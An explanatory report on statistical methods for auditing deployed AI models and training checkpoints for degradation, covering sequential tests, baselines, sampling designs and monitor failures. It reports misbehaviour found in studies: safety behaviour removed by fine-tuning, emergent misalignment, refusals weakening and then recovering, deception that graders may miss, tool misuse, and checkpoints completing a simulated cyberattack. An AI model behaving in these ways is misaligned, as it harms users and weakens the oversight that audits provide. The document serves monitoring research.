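*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that applied the method to two sets of COVID-19 audio recordings, adding up a measure of how far the recent data had moved from the earlier data. For language models, Xie's *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes monitoring scores such as refusal behaviour or how often people correct the model's answers. Xie also warns that successive interactions with a deployed model are rarely independent, because users react to earlier answers.

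### Tests that stay valid at every look

A cumulative-sum chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Some auditors want a firmer guarantee, such as at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they look at the data. An ordinary test can't offer this because, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, an auditor who keeps recalculating it as results arrive is certain to find a "significant" change eventually, even if there is none.

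*Anytime-valid* tests solve this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose a model used to get 80 percent of questions right and the auditor suspects it now gets only 70 percent. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. If the model's accuracy is still 80 percent, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain.

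The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that in such a fair game the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every answer, stop at any time and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole test. If accuracy has dropped to 70 percent, the stake reaches 20 after about 110 answers on average.

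Detection takes longer when the auditor bets on the wrong accuracy. If accuracy has fallen only to 75 percent, a bet on 70 percent hardly grows, and the auditor needs about 2,500 answers to detect the decline. Detection also takes longer when the auditor starts betting before the model declines. After 100 answers from a sound model, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.08, and the auditor then needs about 200 more answers, instead of 110, to detect a fall to 70 percent.

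Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a small neural network to choose the bets. The auditor sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and a program scores the two answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The network converts each score into a number and is trained to make the baseline's numbers higher than the current model's. Each bet multiplies the stake by 1 plus the difference, and the network is then trained on the new answers before the next bet. Because each bet uses a network trained only on earlier answers, the stake can't grow on average if the model's behaviour has not changed. The auditor can also set a tolerance, which reduces every payout slightly so that small differences don't raise an alarm.

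Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral families. They further trained each model, which removed its safety behaviour, and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the least altered Llama versions in almost 80 percent of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of runs, even after 4,000 prompts.

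These experiments compared a fixed original with a fixed altered version, so they do not show how quickly the test would detect a gradual decline. The test also responds to any change, including improvements. When Richter and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with a better translation model, the test raised an alarm in nearly every run after only 100 samples. They warn that the test is not designed to find behaviour that appears only in very specific circumstances, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to score some important behaviours, such as deception.

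### Choosing the next case from the results so far

Zhou and colleagues use a betting method that lets the auditor choose which cases to inspect as results come in. They test two opposing claims. The first is that the model meets a minimum score in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of its inputs. If the auditor wins enough to reject this claim, the model fails. The second is that the auditor's search will find a failing group within m cases. If the auditor wins enough to reject that claim, the model passes.

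An auditor can declare a failure at any time but has to wait to declare a pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test has a useful chance of disproving the second claim before the auditor has used the whole budget. A pass applies only to that auditor's search method, unless the method would eventually find any failing group.

One test of the method used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88 percent of the time overall, but between 58 and 100 percent depending on the category. With a minimum of 83 percent, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories without being told which category a case belonged to. The best version of the test splits the stake among many possible starting times, so that some of it remains even if the auditor begins to find failures late.

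Zhou and colleagues say that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. In their simulations with science questions, however, the auditor that could finish in 15 to 25 cases already knew where the fault lay. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed faulty models. Because an adaptive auditor looks for hard cases, the results also can't show whether the model's average quality has declined.

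### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee of an anytime-valid test depends on how the data arise. Many monitors of this type require *exchangeable* data, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used one to monitor systems that forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. At the 5 percent level, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial exchangeable data, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

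The 135 alarms alone do not prove that the monitor was wrong, because the real data may have contained real changes. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The system was hard to monitor because it kept adjusting itself during monitoring and consecutive forecasts shared most of their target values.

An auditor of language models can avoid much of this dependence by drawing fresh random prompts from a fixed pool for every test. Using ordinary user traffic does not avoid it, because topics come in waves and one user may ask ten related questions. In either case, the auditor should first try the monitor on an unchanged model, as Han and Qu recommend.

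### Why last week is a bad baseline

All these methods can still miss a slow decline if the auditor keeps resetting the baseline to the model's recent scores. Suppose a model starts at 80 percent accuracy and loses a quarter of a point every week, and the auditor compares its score on 1,000 fresh questions with the previous week's. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a quarter-point drop is almost impossible to detect. If the auditor sets the threshold to give false alarms in 2.5 percent of weeks, the declining model triggers an alarm in only about 3.4 percent of weeks, even though it loses 13 points over a year.

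If the auditor instead compares each score with the first week's, the difference keeps growing. By week 20 it is 5 points, and the same test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Averaging over several recent weeks helps only a little, because the average falls as the model declines. The recent average that Chauvin and colleagues use therefore suits sudden changes but not a slow decline. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents and found that a moving baseline can miss an agent that turns harmful slowly enough, while a fixed baseline raises alarms about legitimate learning.

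### Keeping a frozen baseline

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a medical AI's current performance with its performance before deployment, and raising an alarm when the drop exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. This keeps the reference point fixed, but the auditor has to preserve more than a single number.

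The first measurement must be precise because its error affects every later comparison. In the weekly example, a baseline that is 2 points too high makes a sound model appear to have declined by 2 points. The cumulative-sum chart then raises a false alarm every 38 weeks on average instead of every 465. A baseline from 100 questions could easily be wrong by that much. With 6,400 questions, its standard deviation is half a point.

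The auditor should store the original prompts, answers and settings as well as the scores. Anyone who later finds a grading error, or wants to check for a type of harm that nobody had thought of, can then grade the old answers again. But stored answers cover only the questions that the auditor asked at the time.

The test by Richter and colleagues requires the old model to answer new questions, so it needs a preserved copy of that model. The developer can keep one, and anyone can if the model is open. An outside auditor of a closed model usually can't, and depends on the provider to keep the old version running. The copy should run on the same kind of hardware and serving software as the current model, because Kübler and colleagues found that changing these alone can flip some answers.

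The grader must also stay the same. Many audits use another AI model to grade answers, and if its provider updates it, stricter grading can look like a decline in the audited model. The auditor can tell stricter grading from a real decline by having the updated grader mark the stored answers again. Richter and colleagues measured toxicity with an online service that its operator could change, but they used it on both models' answers, so a stricter service would have affected both.

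A stable grader doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini lost most of its accuracy over long dialogues, but a measure of how consistent its replies were rose for a while before slowly declining. As the model failed, its replies became more alike and still read coherently. An auditor who tracked consistency because it was easier to measure than accuracy would have noticed the failure far too late.

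Deliberate updates sometimes require a new baseline. If the auditor accepts a loss of up to 1 point at each update and then resets the baseline, ten updates can lower the score by 10 points without triggering an alarm. The auditor can catch this cumulative loss by comparing the model with the original baseline as well as the newest one.

### Inspecting by the calendar or after an update

Auditors can inspect on a fixed schedule or whenever the provider changes something. If a change causes the degradation, inspecting right after the change can catch the fault before it does much harm. With quarterly inspections and a perfect test, a fault that appears at a random time lasts about six weeks on average before the auditor finds it.

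Even updates that seem unrelated to safety deserve an inspection. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 further on groups of ordinary tasks and found that its answers became more toxic. The most toxic version was trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. Its answers were more toxic than those of a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

Starting the total at half the threshold instead of zero makes the cumulative-sum chart more sensitive after an update. In the weekly example, this reduces the average delay in detecting a 4-point drop from 10.4 to 6.4 weeks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows that false alarms occur only slightly more often, every 430 weeks instead of every 465.

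Outsiders often don't know when a model has been updated, but they can use a cheap test to decide when to run an expensive one. Chauvin and colleagues request a single token from an endpoint and record the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. Doing this every hour costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the hourly algebra test. At $0.14 each, monitoring all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter would cost about $114 a year, if they all returned these probabilities. With about one suspected change per endpoint per year, an auditor could afford a thorough inspection after each suspected change.

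Inspections triggered by updates miss declines that have other causes. A medical model's accuracy can fall without any change to the model, for example when the hospital buys new scanners or treats different patients. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the American regulator, the FDA, included a plan for monitoring after deployment. They say clinicians often check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, and may notice a decline only after patients have been harmed.

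An inspection after an update can also miss a fault by using the wrong test, as when Anthropic's internal testing found no harm from the new line in Claude Code's system prompt. Regular inspections give the auditor more chances to find such faults, provided the tests become broader and the provider can't anticipate the dates.

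## What is the population, and does the sample represent it?

The calculations so far assume that the auditor draws units at random from the whole population. With an AI service, it is often unclear what the units are. A model's name can refer to a set of weights, the groups of servers that run it, customers' configurations of it, or users' *sessions* (single conversations or tasks) with it. The claim an audit can support depends on which of these units the auditor samples.

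| Unit | Example of a fault | What a clean sample supports |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | Further training has made the answers worse | This model performs as well as its baseline on these tests |
| Server group | Some machines run the wrong configuration | At most x percent of server groups are faulty |
| Customer configuration | A customer's settings or system prompt lower quality | At most x percent of configurations are faulty |
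| User session | The user gets a bad answer, whatever the cause | At most x percent of sessions go wrong |

The percentages in the last two rows can differ widely. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers, and each of the ten largest produces 6 percent of all sessions. A fault in the settings of 100 small customers affects 10 percent of customers but only about 4 percent of sessions. If the test always reveals the fault, an auditor needs 22 random customers or 56 random sessions for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If the fault affects one of the ten largest customers instead, the auditor needs 900 random customers or 38 random sessions for the same chance.

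A regulator concerned with total harm would therefore count sessions. A hospital that has bought the service cares about its own configuration, which may rarely appear in a random sample of all sessions. Checkpoints from a training run need separate treatment because each one is trained from the one before.

### Many copies of one model

Copies of the same weights give the same answers to the same questions, except for a few that change because of rounding errors or different hardware. An auditor who has tested one copy thoroughly therefore learns little about the weights by testing 999 more. If further training has damaged the model's medical knowledge, every copy has the same damage. An auditor with access to the files can confirm that the copies are identical by comparing their checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents.

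Testing the extra copies helps find faults in routing, hardware and settings. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 did not change Sonnet 4's weights, so an auditor who questioned only a correctly configured server would not have found it, however many questions they asked.

Sessions on the same deployment share its hardware and settings, so their results tend to be alike, and each extra session adds less information than a session somewhere else. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If the auditor takes m sessions from each deployment, it is:

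> design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is the correlation between the results of two sessions on the same deployment. It is 0 if sharing a deployment makes no difference, and 1 if all sessions on a deployment turn out the same way. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent random sessions that would provide as much information.

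Suppose that an auditor collects 2,000 sessions, 100 from each of 20 deployments, and that r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 2,000 sessions are worth about 336 independent ones. Spreading the same number of sessions over more deployments recovers most of the loss:

| Deployments | Sessions on each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.95 | 336 |
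| 100 | 20 | 1.95 | 1,026 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.20 | 1,667 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 2,000 |

Running ten times as many sessions on the original 20 deployments would raise the effective sample size only from 336 to 393, and it can never exceed 400 (20 divided by 0.05). The auditor seldom knows r in advance but can estimate it from a pilot sample by checking whether fault rates differ between deployments by more than chance. Sessions can also cluster by user, by hour or by type of question, and each kind has its own design effect.

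The design effect applies to averages, such as the share of bad answers. To find faulty deployments, the auditor still has to inspect enough deployments, however many sessions run on each.

### Dividing the sample among groups

Some faults affect only one group of users, such as those who write in a particular language. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in how companies measure their AI systems, classifies 53 percent of the verifiable public incidents it examined as silent. Ordinary software monitoring checks error rates, response times and whether the service is running. A language model can pass all three checks while giving systematically wrong answers to one group.

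An auditor can make sure that such groups appear in the sample by dividing the population into *strata*, groups that do not overlap, and drawing a random sample from each. Region, price tier, hour of day, language and type of customer are natural choices for an AI service. A provider may serve different regions from different data centres, for example.

An auditor who wants a separate claim for every stratum needs a full sample from each one. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 5 percent of a stratum, the auditor needs 45 units from it. Five regions, three price tiers, 24 hours, ten languages and four types of customer make 14,400 combinations, which would require 648,000 units. A smaller plan is to draw 45 units for each hour, 1,080 in all, and spread them evenly over the other characteristics. Every region then gets 216 units and every language 108. This plan will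 probably find a fault that depends on a single characteristic, but it can easily miss one that affects only free users writing in Portuguese in the evening.

For a claim about the whole population, the simplest method is to give each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. If results vary more in some strata than in others, *Neyman allocation* gives a more precise average by sampling each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. The table applies both methods to a sample of 1,000 sessions, with invented fault rates.

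| Language of session | Share of all sessions | Expected fault rate | Proportional sample | Neyman sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 1% | 800 | 617 |
| Other major languages | 15% | 4% | 150 | 228 |
| Rare languages | 5% | 20% | 50 | 155 |

The Neyman sample triples the share of sessions drawn from the riskiest group. Its estimate of the overall fault rate is as precise as one from about 1,400 sessions drawn without strata, which is a useful but modest gain.

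An auditor who oversamples a group has to correct for this afterwards. Suppose the Neyman sample contains 6, 9 and 31 faulty sessions in the three groups. The raw fault rate is 46 in 1,000, or 4.6 percent. To correct it, the auditor multiplies each group's fault rate by its share of all sessions and adds the results, which gives 2.4 percent, about half the raw rate.

Oversampling also does harm if the auditor is wrong about where the risk lies. Suppose the auditor draws 80 percent of the sample from a "high-risk" fifth of the population, but faults are equally common everywhere. After the correction, 1,000 units give only as much precision as 308 drawn at random, because just 200 of them represent the other four fifths. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports a similar result for checks on contractors who train a model further for a client. The auditor replays selected training steps, concentrating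 on those with odd-looking records. In simulations where tampering left no trace in those records, this method needed more checks than uniform sampling.

### Choosing test inputs by their expected risk

Auditors can apply the same methods to the questions they put to a model. Checking an answer often takes an expert, so auditors want to learn as much as possible from a few hundred answers. They can use the model's confidence in each answer, which is easy to obtain, to estimate which ones are likely to be wrong.

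*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight random sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two models that predict steering angles for cars. The researchers used each method to choose 200 inputs and repeated every test 30 times. Some methods grouped inputs into strata by the model's confidence or by a measure of how unusual each input was for the model. Others used these measures to make risky inputs more likely to be drawn, then weighted each result to correct for this.

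Methods that favoured risky inputs found far more errors. On handwritten digits, 200 images drawn at random contained about 15 errors on average, while an adaptive method guided by confidence found about 80. But that method was one of the two worst at estimating the model's accuracy. Most of the others, including plain random sampling, estimated it about equally well. Stratified sampling ranked in the top three in 22 of 24 comparisons of precision, and plain random sampling did so in 12.

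The other poor performer, which combined strata with unequal selection, occasionally gave very inaccurate estimates. Guerriero and colleagues trace these to errors that the model made with high confidence. If an input has one fiftieth of the average chance of selection, an error on it counts as 50 errors. In a sample of 200, that one error raises the estimated error rate by 25 percentage points. Unexpected faults, which an audit most needs to find, therefore distort an estimate weighted by expected risk the most. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the ideal selection probabilities depend on which cases are wrong, which the auditor cannot know before checking them.

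In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated the comparison for language models that classify computer code. They tested 13 methods on 17 models, which had to recognize duplicated code, security flaws or notes about unfinished work. Several methods that earlier studies had recommended did not consistently beat plain random sampling. The two methods that estimated accuracy best divide the whole range of risk scores into strata and sample at random within each one.

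With 200 cases, the typical error of plain random sampling was 3.4 percentage points on the unfinished-work task. The better of the two methods reduced this to between 2.1 and 3.0, depending on the risk score it used. With the best score, it was as accurate as a random sample of roughly 500 cases, but an auditor would have to pick that score in advance. Both methods found about as many faults as plain random sampling, so they are more useful for measuring a fault rate than for finding examples.

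Asgari and colleagues covered only classification, not generated text, because a risk score for a single label does not apply directly to a long answer. The scores are computed from the model's output probabilities or internal states, which many providers do not show to customers.

### Units that the auditor cannot reach

The *sampling frame* is the list or access route from which the auditor draws units. It is often smaller than the population. If an auditor runs every test from one office, in English, on a paid account, at ten in the morning, the frame is narrow even with thousands of tests.

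A clean sample gives no information about units outside the frame. Suppose that the auditor cannot reach a share u of the population and has shown that at most a share b of the rest is faulty. All the unreachable units could be faulty, so the bound for the whole population is:

> u + (1 − u) × b

If u is 5 percent and b is 1 percent, the overall bound is 5.95 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that b is at most 1 percent takes 299 clean units. Ten times as many would lower b to 0.1 percent, but the overall bound would only fall to about 5.1 percent. Gaining access to half of the missing units would lower the overall bound much more.

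This bound assumes the worst case for the missing units. Leaving them out would do no harm if they were like the others, but the auditor needs evidence from outside the sample to show that they are. Omitted units often differ in ways that matter, and a provider that wants to hide a fault can choose what to omit.

In OpenAI's check of GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that connects to the models directly, OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and conversations with attached files. They acknowledge that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic, so their finding of no new type of misbehaviour does not cover a company that runs the model with its own system prompt. If exclusions like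 these removed 30 percent of all use, the worst-case bound on the rate of misbehaviour across all use would exceed 30 percent, however many conversations OpenAI examined.

### Large samples with a slight bias

Even an auditor who can reach every kind of unit may reach faulty ones slightly less often than sound ones. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is exactly the product of three factors:

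> error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation in the population of whatever the auditor is measuring. The correlation ρ measures the link between a unit's value and whether the unit is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero in a large population. Any other way of collecting data can leave it larger, and the effective sample size is then about:

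> f / [(1 − f) × ρ²]

This formula uses the fraction of the population that the records cover, not the number of records. For the same ρ, a million records from a population of a billion provide far less information than a million from a population of two million.

Meng applied this to polls before the American presidential election of 2016. He guessed that all the polls together had reached about 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. By comparing a large survey with the actual result, he estimated ρ for supporters of Donald Trump at about −0.005, which would happen if 0.95 percent of Trump's voters and 1.05 percent of everyone else had answered. Even a ρ this small makes the 2.3 million answers only about as accurate as 400 answers from a true random sample. The real margin of error was about 5 percentage points, while the usual formula for 2.3 million people would have given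 0.06.

The same thing can happen with records of AI sessions. Suppose 2 percent of a service's 100 million sessions are faulty, and the auditor receives logs of about a million. Sound sessions have a 1 percent chance of being in the logs, but faulty ones have only a 0.8 percent chance, perhaps because some of them crash before the system saves them. The fault rate in the logs will be 1.61 percent, with an apparent margin of error of 0.02 points. The true rate is far outside that range, and a random sample of about 1,300 sessions would have given an equally good estimate.

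The auditor cannot detect this bias from the logs, because they contain nothing about the missing sessions. Weighting helps if sessions are missing for a known reason, such as their language, but not much if they are missing because of the fault itself. Meng concludes that weighting often reduces the error but rarely brings it near that of a random sample when the population is large. He recommends giving small, high-quality samples much more influence than their size suggests. An auditor offered a million convenient records should therefore also ask for a few thousand drawn at random from a complete list of sessions.

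### Benchmark prompts and real traffic

A sample of prompts can also misrepresent what users ask. Most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that researchers wrote or selected, often because they are hard. They can show that a model has changed, but not how often it fails for users.

Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters for predicting a new model's behaviour. They took a random sample of real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. They compared the results with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that OpenAI keeps because they have caused misbehaviour before. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the random conversations predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, while the Challenging Prompts did so 54 percent of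 the time, barely better than chance.

An auditor needs a realistic test system as well as realistic prompts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for the misuse of the browser tool as a calculator, first seen in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live service, and much less to the age of the conversations.

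Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better about 64 percent of the time. This accuracy helps somewhat in ranking models but is far too low to support a claim about a small decline.

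Some companies test customer-service agents by having another AI model play the customer. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared such simulated conversations with real ones. In production, 89 percent of conversations contained at most 50 words from the customer, but only 22 percent of the simulated ones did. An agent that misunderstands very short messages would look better in simulation than in use. An auditor could correct for this by giving the short conversations more weight, but 1,000 simulated conversations would then give an estimate only about as precise as 280 unweighted ones. The simulated conversations might also still differ from real ones in ways other than length.

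Faults can become more common in real traffic because the users have changed, even if the model hasn't. For example, the share of wrong answers may rise if more students arrive in September. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. An auditor can use a fixed set of prompts to check whether the model has changed, and a random sample of current traffic to estimate how often users meet the fault.

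### Why not scan every log?

A provider that stores its users' sessions could have an AI model grade all of them. This would remove the risk that a sample happens to include no sessions affected by a fault, and it would suit faults that a program can recognize with certainty, such as empty answers. Grading on a large scale is feasible, as Williams and colleagues had automated graders analyse about 1.3 million conversations. Meng's calculations also give the idea some support. He would probably trust records covering 80 percent of a population more than a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate, though he is much less sure about records covering half.

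Grader error is the main difficulty when faults are rare. Suppose a full scan covers 10 million sessions, 1 in 10,000 of them faulty, and the grader catches 99 percent of faulty sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of sound ones. It will flag about 11,000 sessions, of which only 990 are faulty. If the fault rate then doubles, the number of flags rises by about 9 percent. It would rise about as much if the fault rate stayed the same and the grader began to flag 0.11 percent of sound sessions, so the flag count alone cannot distinguish a serious decline in the model from a tiny change in the grader.

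A small sample can help distinguish a real rise in faults from a change in the grader. If people review 500 of the flagged sessions, chosen at random, they should find about 45 real faults at the original rate, about 83 if the rate has doubled, and about 41 if only the grader has changed. So the auditor still needs to sample, but can use the scan to decide where.

Faults that the grader misses are harder to measure. If reviewers check 3,000 random sessions that the grader has passed and find no fault, up to 0.1 percent of such sessions could still be faulty at 95 percent confidence. That is about 10,000 sessions, ten times the number of faulty sessions in this example. The auditor can test the grader on known faults instead, but a good result on those does not show that the grader would recognize a new kind. Williams and colleagues add that finding deceptive behaviour often depends on reading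 the model's reasoning, which may be less legible in future models.

A "full" scan also covers only the logs that exist and that the auditor may read. Privacy choices removed categories of use from OpenAI's study, and the bound for unreachable units applies to unreachable logs too. The excluded categories can change over time. If a provider lets more customers opt out of storage, the fault rate in the remaining logs can fall even if the model hasn't improved. Outside auditors usually have no access to users' logs, so they have to create their own sessions and sample the service through its public endpoints.

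## How should checkpoints made during training be sampled?

Each checkpoint is made by further training the one before it, rather than existing alongside the others as servers and user sessions do. Neighbouring checkpoints are therefore usually very alike, and a fault in one is strong evidence about those just after it. This differs from warheads, where a defect in one is often weak evidence about the next.

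Most checkpoints are never released to users, but auditors have reasons to test them. A developer who finds a fault in the finished model can test earlier checkpoints to learn when the fault began and which training data were in use at the time. Earlier checkpoints also show whether safety was falling as the release approached. The developer's staff may also already be using one of them.

### A planned grid

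Suppose a training run saves 1,000 checkpoints and the auditor can test only 20. If the auditor picks them at random, the longest untested stretch will be about 170 checkpoints on average. Testing every 50th checkpoint instead leaves no untested stretch longer than 49.

Such a *grid* relies on faults lasting at least as long as the gap between inspected checkpoints. The table gives the chance of finding a single unbroken fault that starts at a random point, assuming the test always recognizes it.

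| Checkpoints affected | Every 50th checkpoint | 20 random checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 18% |
| 25 | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | 100% | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% |

A grid works poorly when a fault recurs at the same interval as the grid. Suppose training cycles through the same kinds of data every 50 checkpoints, and the fault is present in 10 of each 50. The grid samples the same point in every cycle, so it has only a 20 percent chance of finding the fault, while 20 random checkpoints have a 99 percent chance. As a compromise, the auditor can divide the run into blocks of 50 and pick one checkpoint at random from each. This also has a 99 percent chance of finding the recurring fault, and an 83 percent chance of finding a single fault that lasts 50 checkpoints.

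### Finding the onset by halving

If the first checkpoint is sound and the last is faulty, the auditor can find where the fault began by repeatedly halving the search. In a run with 1,000 checkpoints, the auditor first tests checkpoint 500. If it is faulty, the fault began in the first half of the run, and if it is sound, in the second half. The auditor then tests the middle of that half, and continues in the same way until one checkpoint remains. This takes at most ten tests, while testing the checkpoints in order could take hundreds.

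All ten tests have to be right, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the checkpoints. If each test is right 90 percent of the time, the search succeeds only 35 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of success, each test must be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

Halving is also reliable only if the fault persists once it has begun. Suppose that checkpoints 201 to 400 are faulty, the next 400 are sound, and everything from 801 onwards is faulty. The search finds checkpoint 500 sound, discards everything before it and ends at 801, which is 600 checkpoints after the true onset. The developer will then look for the cause in the wrong training data. If the fault disappears for good before training ends, the last checkpoint passes and the search never starts.

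A safer plan is to test checkpoints at regular intervals first, then run a binary search only in the gaps where a faulty checkpoint follows a sound one. If the first round tests every 50th checkpoint, each search takes six more tests. In the example, the first round detects both episodes, and finding where each one starts brings the total to 32 tests.

### How abruptly models change

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which *fine-tuning* teaches a model a narrow bad habit and the model becomes harmful on unrelated subjects too. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They saved about eight checkpoints in each run of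 about 40 steps. To measure misalignment, they had each model complete 240 sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was hardly different from its secure-code copy until step 8, then got sharply worse. By the end of training it scored 3.1 points lower than the copy in one run and 4.4 points lower in another. At step 8 it had already learned at least 93 percent of the coding task, so a developer who watched only its progress on the task would have had no warning.

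The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely we can tell how sudden the change was. Schreiber and Goldstein give the gap as five steps, but many of the steps in their results are multiples of four, which suggests a gap of four. At 128 examples per step, the model saw 512 to 640 examples between tests, and the change could have happened anywhere among them.

Results from one run also predict the next run's poorly. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their runs. For one of them, Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, although the runs differed only in random seed. "Safe" here means the test found no statistically significant difference, so a larger test might have found the damage earlier. The onset also depends on what the auditor measures. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the general test found no significant misalignment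 until after step 36, but a test of truthfulness found a decline at about step 3.

A change that looks sudden may be a smooth one that speeds up. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the loss of safety early in fine-tuning grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If a whole run followed this law exactly, only 6 percent of the final loss would occur in the first half and 59 percent would occur in the last fifth. If the final loss were 20 points and the auditor's test could detect a loss of 5, the test would find nothing until 71 percent of the run was over. Clean results from early checkpoints are therefore weak evidence about later ones, and an auditor who suspects this pattern should place more of the sampled checkpoints towards the end.

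The right spacing also depends on the training method. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misalignment appears in far fewer steps when a model learns to copy example answers than when it learns from rewards for its own answers (reinforcement learning).

Faults can appear during training and then mostly disappear. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that contained nothing harmful but still weakened the models' refusals. In one setting, a small Llama model began to comply with harmful requests early in training, then largely recovered by step 300. An auditor who tested only the last checkpoint would have missed most of the problem.

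In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misaligned answers became common in the first phase, then became much rarer after only 40 examples of safe advice. Much of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the safe answers about as long as the risky ones. Superficial features of the data can evidently affect how long a fault lasts, so an auditor can't assume that a fault will persist until a later checkpoint. When training has distinct phases, the sampling grid should include the last checkpoint from each phase.

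### Can the test tell two checkpoints apart?

Sampling checkpoints at closer intervals is useful only if the test can distinguish between them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reported that the newer one completed it in 6 of 10. These figures concern a gain in capability, but detecting a decline poses the same statistical problem.

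*Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two checkpoints were equally capable. Here it is about 0.37, so ten attempts each are too few to tell them apart. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes, against the older one's 3, for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. Distinguishing a true success rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent takes about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, by the formula for comparing two success rates. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 attempts could use 4 billion tokens per checkpoint.

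The newer checkpoint was probably better. It also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combines results from several benchmarks, describes the April version of the model as much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. An auditor can learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed, which distinguishes a near miss from an early failure. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps.

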